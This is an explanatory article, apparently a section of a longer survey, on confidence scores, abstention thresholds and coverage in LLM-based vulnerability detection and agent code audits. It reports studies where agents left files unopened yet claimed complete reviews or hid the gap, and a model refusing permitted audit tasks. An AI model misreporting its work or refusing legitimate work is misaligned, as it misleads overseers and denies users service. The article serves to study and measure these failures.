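Tools that give a confidence score with each verdict can easily be compared at the same coverage. At 40% coverage, for example, the comparison includes only the errors in the most confident 40% of each tool's verdicts. *HALLMARK* compares false alarm rates at 90% coverage, after removing the least confident 10% of each tool's verdicts.

A tool without a confidence score has only one coverage level and one error rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares such a tool with an adjustable one at the same coverage. If a model trained to abstain answers 73% of questions, the researchers set the other tool's threshold so that it also answers 73%, then compare the two error rates.

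Neither curve can be drawn for tools without scores, such as the 25 combinations of model and prompt in PromptAudit. The published counts don't show which verdicts a model would have withheld first. The five votes in self-consistency could have supplied a rough score, since a 5–0 vote suggests more confidence than a 3–2 vote, but Camarato and colleagues published only totals.

Knowing each tool's error rate at a single coverage level is sometimes enough to compare them. A tool can lower its coverage by withholding verdicts at random, which leaves the expected error rate of its remaining verdicts unchanged. Suppose Tool A has a 10% error rate at 95% coverage and Tool B has a 15% error rate at 40% coverage. Tool A could drop to 40% coverage at random and still have an expected error rate of 10%, so it is better at that coverage. If Tool B's error rate were 5%, these figures would not show which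 tool is better at 40% coverage, because the error rate of Tool A's most confident 40% could be above or below 5%.

Tools with equal coverage can also create different amounts of work for reviewers, who have to check flagged functions as well as unjudged ones. A team could instead match the total number of functions sent for review and compare how many vulnerabilities each tool finds. Herzog and colleagues partly do this by setting a monthly quota of rejected apps equal to the number that analysts can label.

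### Where an LLM's confidence comes from

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model.

- **Token probabilities.** A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives VULNERABLE 0.60 and SAFE 0.20, the confidence in VULNERABLE, counting only those two, is 0.75. For a longer answer, the usual score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71.
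- **Stated confidence.** The software asks the model for a number between 0 and 1.
- **Agreement between samples.** The software asks the same question several times and takes the share of replies that match the most common answer. If four replies out of five are VULNERABLE, the score is 0.8.

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost. With five readable votes on two labels, the majority label's share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so many functions will get the same score.

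In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked four open models to choose the better of two chatbot replies and checked their choices against three sets of human preferences. Stated confidence was the worst measure for separating right choices from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.45 to 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 for token probabilities.

However, stated confidence often scored better on calibration, which measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. For Qwen2.5-14B on one dataset, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 0.11 for stated confidence and 0.23 for token probabilities. The results are compatible because a judge that reports 0.8 every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to choose which verdicts to withhold. Abstention requires a score that ranks errors below correct verdicts, even if the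 scores are too high.

The best score also depends on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a second query in which a model checks its own answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, the error rate at 80% coverage was 36.9% with average token probability and 27.1% with the self-check. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the self-check had an error rate of 39.5%, while a simpler score based on the sum of the token log-probabilities had 37.5%.

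There is less evidence about code. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models how likely it was that code they had just written was secure. All three tended to be overconfident, and calibration was worse for code that belonged to a larger project. Calibration may differ when models judge code they didn't write, so a team should test a model's confidence scores on labelled code like its own before using them to decide what to skip.

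### Setting a threshold with a target error rate

A curve shows what happened on a test set. SCOPE tries to go further and choose a threshold that will keep the error rate among accepted judgments below a target on new inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of examples with known answers. In the experiments, this was 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies.
2. Run the judge on each example and record its choice and an uncertainty score. SCOPE shows the two replies in both orders and averages the probabilities, so that a habit of favouring the first reply doesn't pass for confidence.
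3. Pick a target error rate α, such as 10%. For each possible threshold, add up the accepted examples, counting −α for a right choice and 1 − α for a wrong one. Keep the most permissive threshold whose total is −1 or less.
4. Accept new judgments whose uncertainty is at or below that threshold, and abstain on the rest.

With a 10% error target, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration examples may include at most 9 errors, because 9 × 0.9 − 91 × 0.1 = −1. This is one fewer than 10% of 100, which leaves a margin for the new input. A threshold that accepts no errors must accept at least ten examples.

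Stricter error targets require many more accepted examples. A 1% target requires at least 100 without an error. If 1% of a project's functions are vulnerable, a team would have to label a random sample of about 10,000 functions to apply that target to the vulnerable ones alone.

Badshah and colleagues present a theorem that this procedure keeps the expected error rate among accepted judgments at or below α. The theorem assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input could swap places without changing their joint probability. Random draws from the same pool of code satisfy this assumption.

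The theorem fails in some cases, however. One example is a judge that is wrong 15% of the time and has a random uncertainty score, so no threshold can lower its error rate. In about one calibration set in five, its ten most confident judgments will all be right by luck. Those ten are enough to set a threshold for a 10% error target, but 15% of the judgments accepted afterwards will be wrong. The proof swaps the new input with a calibration example and keeps the threshold fixed, although the swap could change the threshold.

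The problem should be small when the score ranks errors well and the calibration set is large. In the experiments, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for a 10% target. A team that needs a firm guarantee could use older methods that place a cautious confidence bound on the error rate. These methods reject more inputs, which is why Badshah and colleagues set out to improve on them.

Coverage varied far more than the error rate. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, the judges answered these shares.

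| Target error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

### A tool that answers nothing can meet the target

If no threshold qualifies, SCOPE abstains on everything, which satisfies the bound trivially, as Badshah and colleagues note in their proof.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, August 2026) addresses this weakness. In the study, six open language models classified network-attack alerts by attack type. The software acted on an alert only if exactly one type remained plausible after calibration, and otherwise left it to an analyst. The method limits generalized risk, the share of all alerts that the software handles wrongly, which equals the share it handles multiplied by the error rate among them.

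A tool can therefore meet the limit by handling very few alerts, even if it gets many of them wrong. In one of Li's tests, Gemma-2 9B handled 9.9% of alerts and got 36.3% of those wrong. Those errors made up 3.6% of all alerts, within the 5% limit.

Li's solution is to require both a maximum risk and a minimum action rate, which is the share of alerts the software handles. A tool that abstains on every alert therefore fails. If the software handles at least 80% of all alerts and gets at most 5% of all alerts wrong, then it handles at least 75% of all alerts correctly. Its error rate among the alerts it handles is at most 5/80, or 6.25%.

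Li measures the action rate on a separate sample and subtracts an allowance for chance based on the sample's size. In one case, Mistral 7B handled 38.0% of 1,288 alerts, and subtracting 3.0 points gave a 90%-confidence lower bound of 35.0%. With a minimum of 50%, 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset passed, and only the Mistral case and the Gemma case failed. The check needs no labels, so a team could run it on its own code.

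For vulnerability detection, a minimum action rate over all functions isn't enough. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, a program that labels every function SAFE has an action rate of 100% and a risk of 1%, which meets both of Li's example limits. Li's experiments could not reveal this problem because they included only alerts from real attacks. A code classifier should have to meet a separate risk limit and minimum coverage for vulnerable functions. Checking these requires labels.

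*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* shows that a guarantee that holds overall can fall far short for a rare class. The study used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels for each case, and aimed for the set to contain the true label 90% of the time. With one threshold for all classes, the set contained the true label in only 30.5% of rare-class cases, averaged over 15 datasets and many models. Separate thresholds for each class raised this to 92.2%.

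### When the code changes or an attacker chooses it

Guarantees based on exchangeability no longer apply when new code differs from the calibration code, such as when a team adopts another language or starts using an AI coding assistant. In *X-LocVul*, for example, Le and Huynh (2026) chose a threshold for flagging vulnerable functions on one set of C and C++ code and then applied it to later code. The classifier still scored a random vulnerable function above a random safe one 78% of the time. But almost no scores reached the threshold, and the classifier found none of the vulnerable functions. Its accuracy was still 96.6%, because only 3.4% of the functions were vulnerable.

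That threshold separated SAFE from VULNERABLE, not answers from abstentions, but an abstention threshold depends on the same kind of scores. Le and Huynh recommend recording the calibration data, date and conditions with each threshold, and recalibrating when monitoring shows the data have changed.

A change in the data may reduce coverage instead of increasing errors. When Li moved thresholds between datasets, the risk stayed below the 5% limit in all eight tests, but the share of alerts handled correctly ranged from 4.3% to 100%. A team would quickly notice a drop in coverage, but a rise in confident errors is harder to see. Herzog and colleagues found that one malware detector's errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical of its training data. They reset their thresholds every month using recent unlabelled scores, which can keep the number of abstentions near a quota but can't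 show whether the accepted verdicts are right.

An attacker who wants to get a flaw into a project can keep rewriting the code until the tool confidently labels it SAFE. *SoK* found that superficial changes consistently misled the vulnerability detectors it tested. A 1% error rate on ordinary code doesn't limit how often such an attack succeeds, because the attacker needs only one error and can search for it.

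Abstaining on low-confidence verdicts offers little protection here, since the attacker is aiming for high confidence. A team can have people review a random sample of the functions the tool accepted as SAFE. If the reviewers check 300 and find no flaws, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted functions are vulnerable, assuming the reviewers miss nothing. The review would reveal a general decline in the tool's judgment but would probably miss a single planted flaw among 10,000 functions.

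## What counts as reviewed when an agent audits a whole project?

Code counts as reviewed when a record shows that the agent read it and checked it for the kind of flaw the audit was looking for. A classifier returns a verdict for each function, so a missing verdict is at least recorded as UNKNOWN. An agent that audits a project chooses which files to explore and returns a list of suspected flaws. If a function isn't on the list, readers can't tell whether the agent examined it and found nothing wrong or never opened the file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports that agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the reviews it tested.

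*Project-level coverage* is the share of a project's files or lines that the agent read. It is a weaker measure than a classifier's coverage, because reading a file does not produce a verdict on it.

### What a log can show

An agent's report can omit a real flaw for several reasons besides a wrong judgment, and some of these are easier to identify from a log than others.

| What happened | What a log can show |
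|---|---|
| The agent never opened the file | Which files and lines its commands returned |
| It opened the file but didn't follow the path to the flaw | Which lines it read, but not how well it analysed them |
| It suspected the flaw, but a later check removed the finding | The removed finding, if the software saves it |
| The run ended early | The error or limit that ended it, if the software recognises it as a failure |

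Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code read code mainly by running commands, which they save in a session file. Asymmetric Research's *Understanding Agents* describes a tool that uses these files to map which lines an agent read and which subtask it was working on at the time. To try the tool, the company asked agents to search OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, for a flaw that would let an attacker run code before logging in.

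GPT-5.4 read a median of about 8,300 lines per run at medium reasoning effort and 17,700 at the highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 read more than 30,000. An agent can't find a flaw in code it never read, but Asymmetric Research warns against assuming that reading more is better, since close study of a small, complex component may be more valuable than a quick look at everything.

A log can also list files as read when the agent no longer retains what it found in them. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an account of how the internet infrastructure company scans its own code, reports that an agent's context fills up after about an hour and the model loses track of bugs it has already found.

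### Reports that claim more than the agent read

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models sets of files to review, including the code of a billing service to audit for security. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Each set fit in every model's context window, so every agent had room to read all the files. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's commands.

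| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

In 80.4% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap. The miss rates are harder to compare because many of the agents that admitted a gap were reviewing mathematical proofs, where the defects were especially hard to spot.

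Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. These rates and the totals imply that about four-fifths of the missed defects involved lines the agent had not read. Counting opened files would not catch all of these cases, since 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read fewer than half the lines.

Telling agents to divide the work among subagents increased the share of complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent didn't disclose the gap in its report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

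These rates probably don't apply to small, simple jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the problem.

### Known flaws in whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* compared two general coding agents, five specialised tools built on language models and four traditional static analysers. It measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 155 of them in Java and the rest in C or C++. It then ran the tools on 24 active projects or parts of projects to see how many of their warnings were false. The table gives results for some of the tools. IRIS combines a language model with the static analyser CodeQL.

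| Tool | Known Java flaws found | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java | Average model cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 81.9% | 74.1% | 81.8% | $9.67 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 63.9% | 9.1% | 31.8% | $5.38 |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 31.4% | – | 78.7% | $2.02 |
| SpotBugs | 14.8% | – | 86.2% | None |
| CodeQL | 14.2% | 86.0% | 77.0% | None |
| Semgrep | 6.7% | 100% | 92.7% | None |

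The recall figures for IRIS and Semgrep cover four of the five Java flaw types. The most expensive tool, RepoAudit, cost an average of $172.77 per project with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and as much as $1,247.66 for a single project.

Claude Code found more of the known flaws, but Codex appears to have found more real flaws in the active projects. Codex itself labelled the warnings there, marking 35 of its own 44 as true and 28 of Claude Code's 131. This is an obvious source of bias, but people checked up to five true and five false warnings per tool and project, which was enough to cover all of Codex's own.

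Some tools missed flaws because they never examined the relevant code. RepoAudit starts from a list of functions that might lead to a flaw, such as those that allocate memory, and traces what happens next. With GPT-5.4, it found none of 50 known memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. When the researchers supplied the projects' own functions for allocating and releasing memory, it found 24. The same information raised Codex's count from 34 to 45 and Claude Code's from 40 to 48.

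On at least one active project, RepoAudit used zero tokens, so the language model read no code, probably because the tool found none of its starting functions there. RepoAudit gave no warnings on any of the three projects tested for memory leaks. This appears as 0 in a results table, as would a thorough search that found nothing. RepoAudit also lost findings when the model's descriptions of code paths were incomplete or the software could not parse them.

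The general agents' session logs show that an agent can open a file without analysing its paths correctly. In one case, Codex and Claude Code both searched a file of more than 17,000 lines for functions that allocate memory, but neither noticed the project's own allocation function, `nlmsg_new`, and both missed the leak. In another, Claude Code judged a path safe because the program released the memory later, but the function could return before reaching that line, so the path leaked. A log of opened files would mark the code as read in both cases.

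Token counts also give an upper bound on how much of a large project an agent read. Keycloak, a Java login system, has about 6 million lines. Codex used at most 6 million input tokens on any project, and Claude Code used at most 14.6 million. If a line takes about ten tokens, Codex read at most a tenth of Keycloak and Claude Code at most a quarter. The real shares were probably much smaller, because the token totals include instructions and repeated text. Reading so little may have been reasonable, since the task was to find one type of web flaw and much of the code would be irrelevant. Codex reported two flaws in Keycloak, both judged real, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the project.

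An agent that reports one flaw may not have fully reviewed the file, because it can miss another flaw a few lines below. *MultiVulnBench*, a benchmark with up to nine vulnerabilities per file, therefore measures the share of files in which a model identifies every vulnerability.

### How much does one clean report tell you?

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* ran each language-model configuration once, so its results could change on a repeat run. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) measured this kind of variation by testing 50 models on 50 public CVEs, with ten independent runs per model on each CVE, or 25,000 trials in total. The researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models found on some runs and missed on others.

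The best model for a single pass would find an average of 26.7 of the 50, or 53%. If a team thinks a module has a 20% chance of containing a flaw of this kind, one clean report from that model would be useful but would only lower the chance to about 10%.

More runs help, but less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. If every run had a fixed 50% chance of detecting a flaw, ten runs would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. The researchers fitted a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of detection vary, and found more variation than a fixed chance would produce (κ ≈ 6.8). If κ is the usual concentration parameter, ten runs would all miss a flaw with an average detection chance of 50% about 1.8% of the time, roughly 18 times as often. Ten clean reports from one model are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent checks would be.

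If repeated runs mostly open the same files, they provide little information about the rest of the project. In the OpenSSH logs, a single GPT-5.4 run opened roughly 24 to 40 files, depending on the reasoning effort, and five runs together opened only 40 to 62. Asymmetric Research notes that caching might make repeated runs of the same model more alike.

Using several models can find more flaws for less money. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, the target was at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the 50 CVEs. Repeated scans with the best single-pass model cost $41 to reach that target, while a mix of cheap models cost less than $1. The target counts only detections, so a mix that also raised many false alarms could still meet it.

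The 53% figure shouldn't be applied to vulnerabilities in general, because the selection left out those that models always find and those they never find, even with repeated scans. Cloudflare reports a similar figure from its own code. One run of its original audit prompt found about half the bugs that several runs would catch, and those it found were mostly the simpler ones. The total number of bugs in that code is unknown.

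### Findings that disappear before the report

Many audit tools try to disprove a suspected flaw before showing it to anyone. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, for example, the product of that name tests promising findings in an isolated environment first. This spares reviewers many false alarms, but it also changes the denominator of the reported error rate. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, a small code-review study with eight cases, writes the error rate as:

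error rate = wrong findings kept / all findings kept

This formula leaves out findings that the tool dropped. Suppose an agent has 100 candidate findings, 40 of them real, and a filter removes 60.

| | Real | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Dropped by the filter | 10 | 50 | – |
| In the report | 30 | 10 | 25% |

The error rate falls from 60% to 25%, but the report doesn't show that ten real flaws were dropped. Kwon points out that dropping findings improves the rate only if the filter tends to remove wrong ones, and proposes treating a run as incomplete until someone or something has checked the dropped findings.

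The dropped group can be large. Cloudflare's agents produced 20,799 candidates, and about 12,057 survived validation. The other 8,700 or so include duplicates, findings that still needed someone to reproduce them, and findings that a second agent judged false. Cloudflare does not estimate how many of the findings judged false were real.

Cloudflare also treats a finding as fake unless the agent can supply a working test that demonstrates it. An agent could fail to demonstrate a real flaw because it lacks the right tools, so Cloudflare lets agents request what they need. One agent asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm an attack. The system reruns the task once a person provides the missing tool, so a finding that might have been dropped without a record is logged as delayed instead.

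### Runs that end early

An unfinished run can also look like a clean one. Cloudflare found that a temporary error from a model provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text in a successful response. Its software then recorded the task as finished with no findings. The company now checks the response text as well as the status code. It also treats any search that ends with no findings as "shallow" and runs it again, because a suspiciously quick finish usually means something crashed.

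An audit can stop for reasons unrelated to the code or the model, as when OpenAI pauses paid Codex Security scans because funding is unavailable. A model can also refuse to start an audit, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on all three code-review tasks set by Smyth and colleagues. An audit report should therefore state whether each planned task finished and, if not, why.

### An audit that reports coverage beside F1

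In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) measured coverage and accuracy together in a different kind of security audit. They tested agents on IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for certifying an organisation's IT security, using a fictional company and an answer key written by experts.

In one step, the agent assigns standard modules, each with a list of security requirements, to the company's components. A web server might get one module for servers in general and another for web servers. A component with no module gets no requirements, so the rest of the audit may skip it. The answer key has 137 correct assignments for 84 components. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

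| Model | F1 | Component coverage | Components covered | Correct assignments per covered component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.6% | 40.5% | 34 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5% | 19.0% | 16 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.8% | 96.4% | 81 | 1.23 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.9% | 96.4% | 81 | 1.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.7% | 95.2% | 80 | 1.25 |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest F1, but it made the most correct assignments per component it covered. Its main problem was that it skipped 68 of the 84 components. It may have covered components that needed more modules than average, so the last column doesn't prove that its judgment was better. From F1 alone, a reader would think the model is bad at the task, but the more urgent fix is to make it process every component.

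These coverage figures also assume a complete list of components. Muth and Margraf tested each step separately, giving the agents the correct results from the previous step. When the agents had to compile the list themselves, the best performer, Claude 4.5 Haiku, found only 57.3% of the entries. If it found the 84 components at the same rate and then covered 96.4% of those, its overall coverage would be about 55%. A code audit has the same weakness if its list of files leaves out a repository.

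The final step shows that an agent can answer every item and still be mostly wrong. The agents had to judge whether the company met each of 3,497 requirements, and the four models with published counts gave an answer for every one. The best accuracy was 32%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 82%, because the fictional company met most of the requirements. The four permitted answers were "yes", "no", "partially" and "dispensable", so an agent could not report that it had found too little evidence. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, although the answer key has only 97 "no" answers.

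### What audit tools disclose

Some audit tools now report what they examined as well as what they found. OpenAI says each Codex Security scan saves a coverage file alongside its findings. According to *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, the file lists the parts of the code the tool reviewed, the parts it excluded and any work it put off. Apache's *asvs_bundle* is part of an audit pipeline that checks code against a list of security requirements. For each requirement, it returns the number of files analysed, skipped and available, so readers can calculate the share analysed.

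Other companies describe coverage as a feature of the product. Aikido's *What AI Code Audit Finds* says its audit treats the whole repository as in scope, and Hyrax's *Inside the audit* says its audit reads every file. A customer would need figures for each run to check these claims, since a file can be in scope without the agent opening it. The results from Smyth and colleagues are also a good reason to compile those figures from the agent's recorded commands instead of asking it what it read.

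Counting files still doesn't show what the agent was looking for. Cloudflare divides each repository into areas and tracks every combination of area and type of attack. If its agents have tested the login code for injection attacks but not for timing attacks, the system records a gap and creates a task to test for timing attacks there. Nobody has a complete list of the real bugs in a codebase, so Cloudflare does not claim to know what share of vulnerabilities it misses. It monitors whether coverage is still growing and whether repeated runs keep finding new bugs, which they do.
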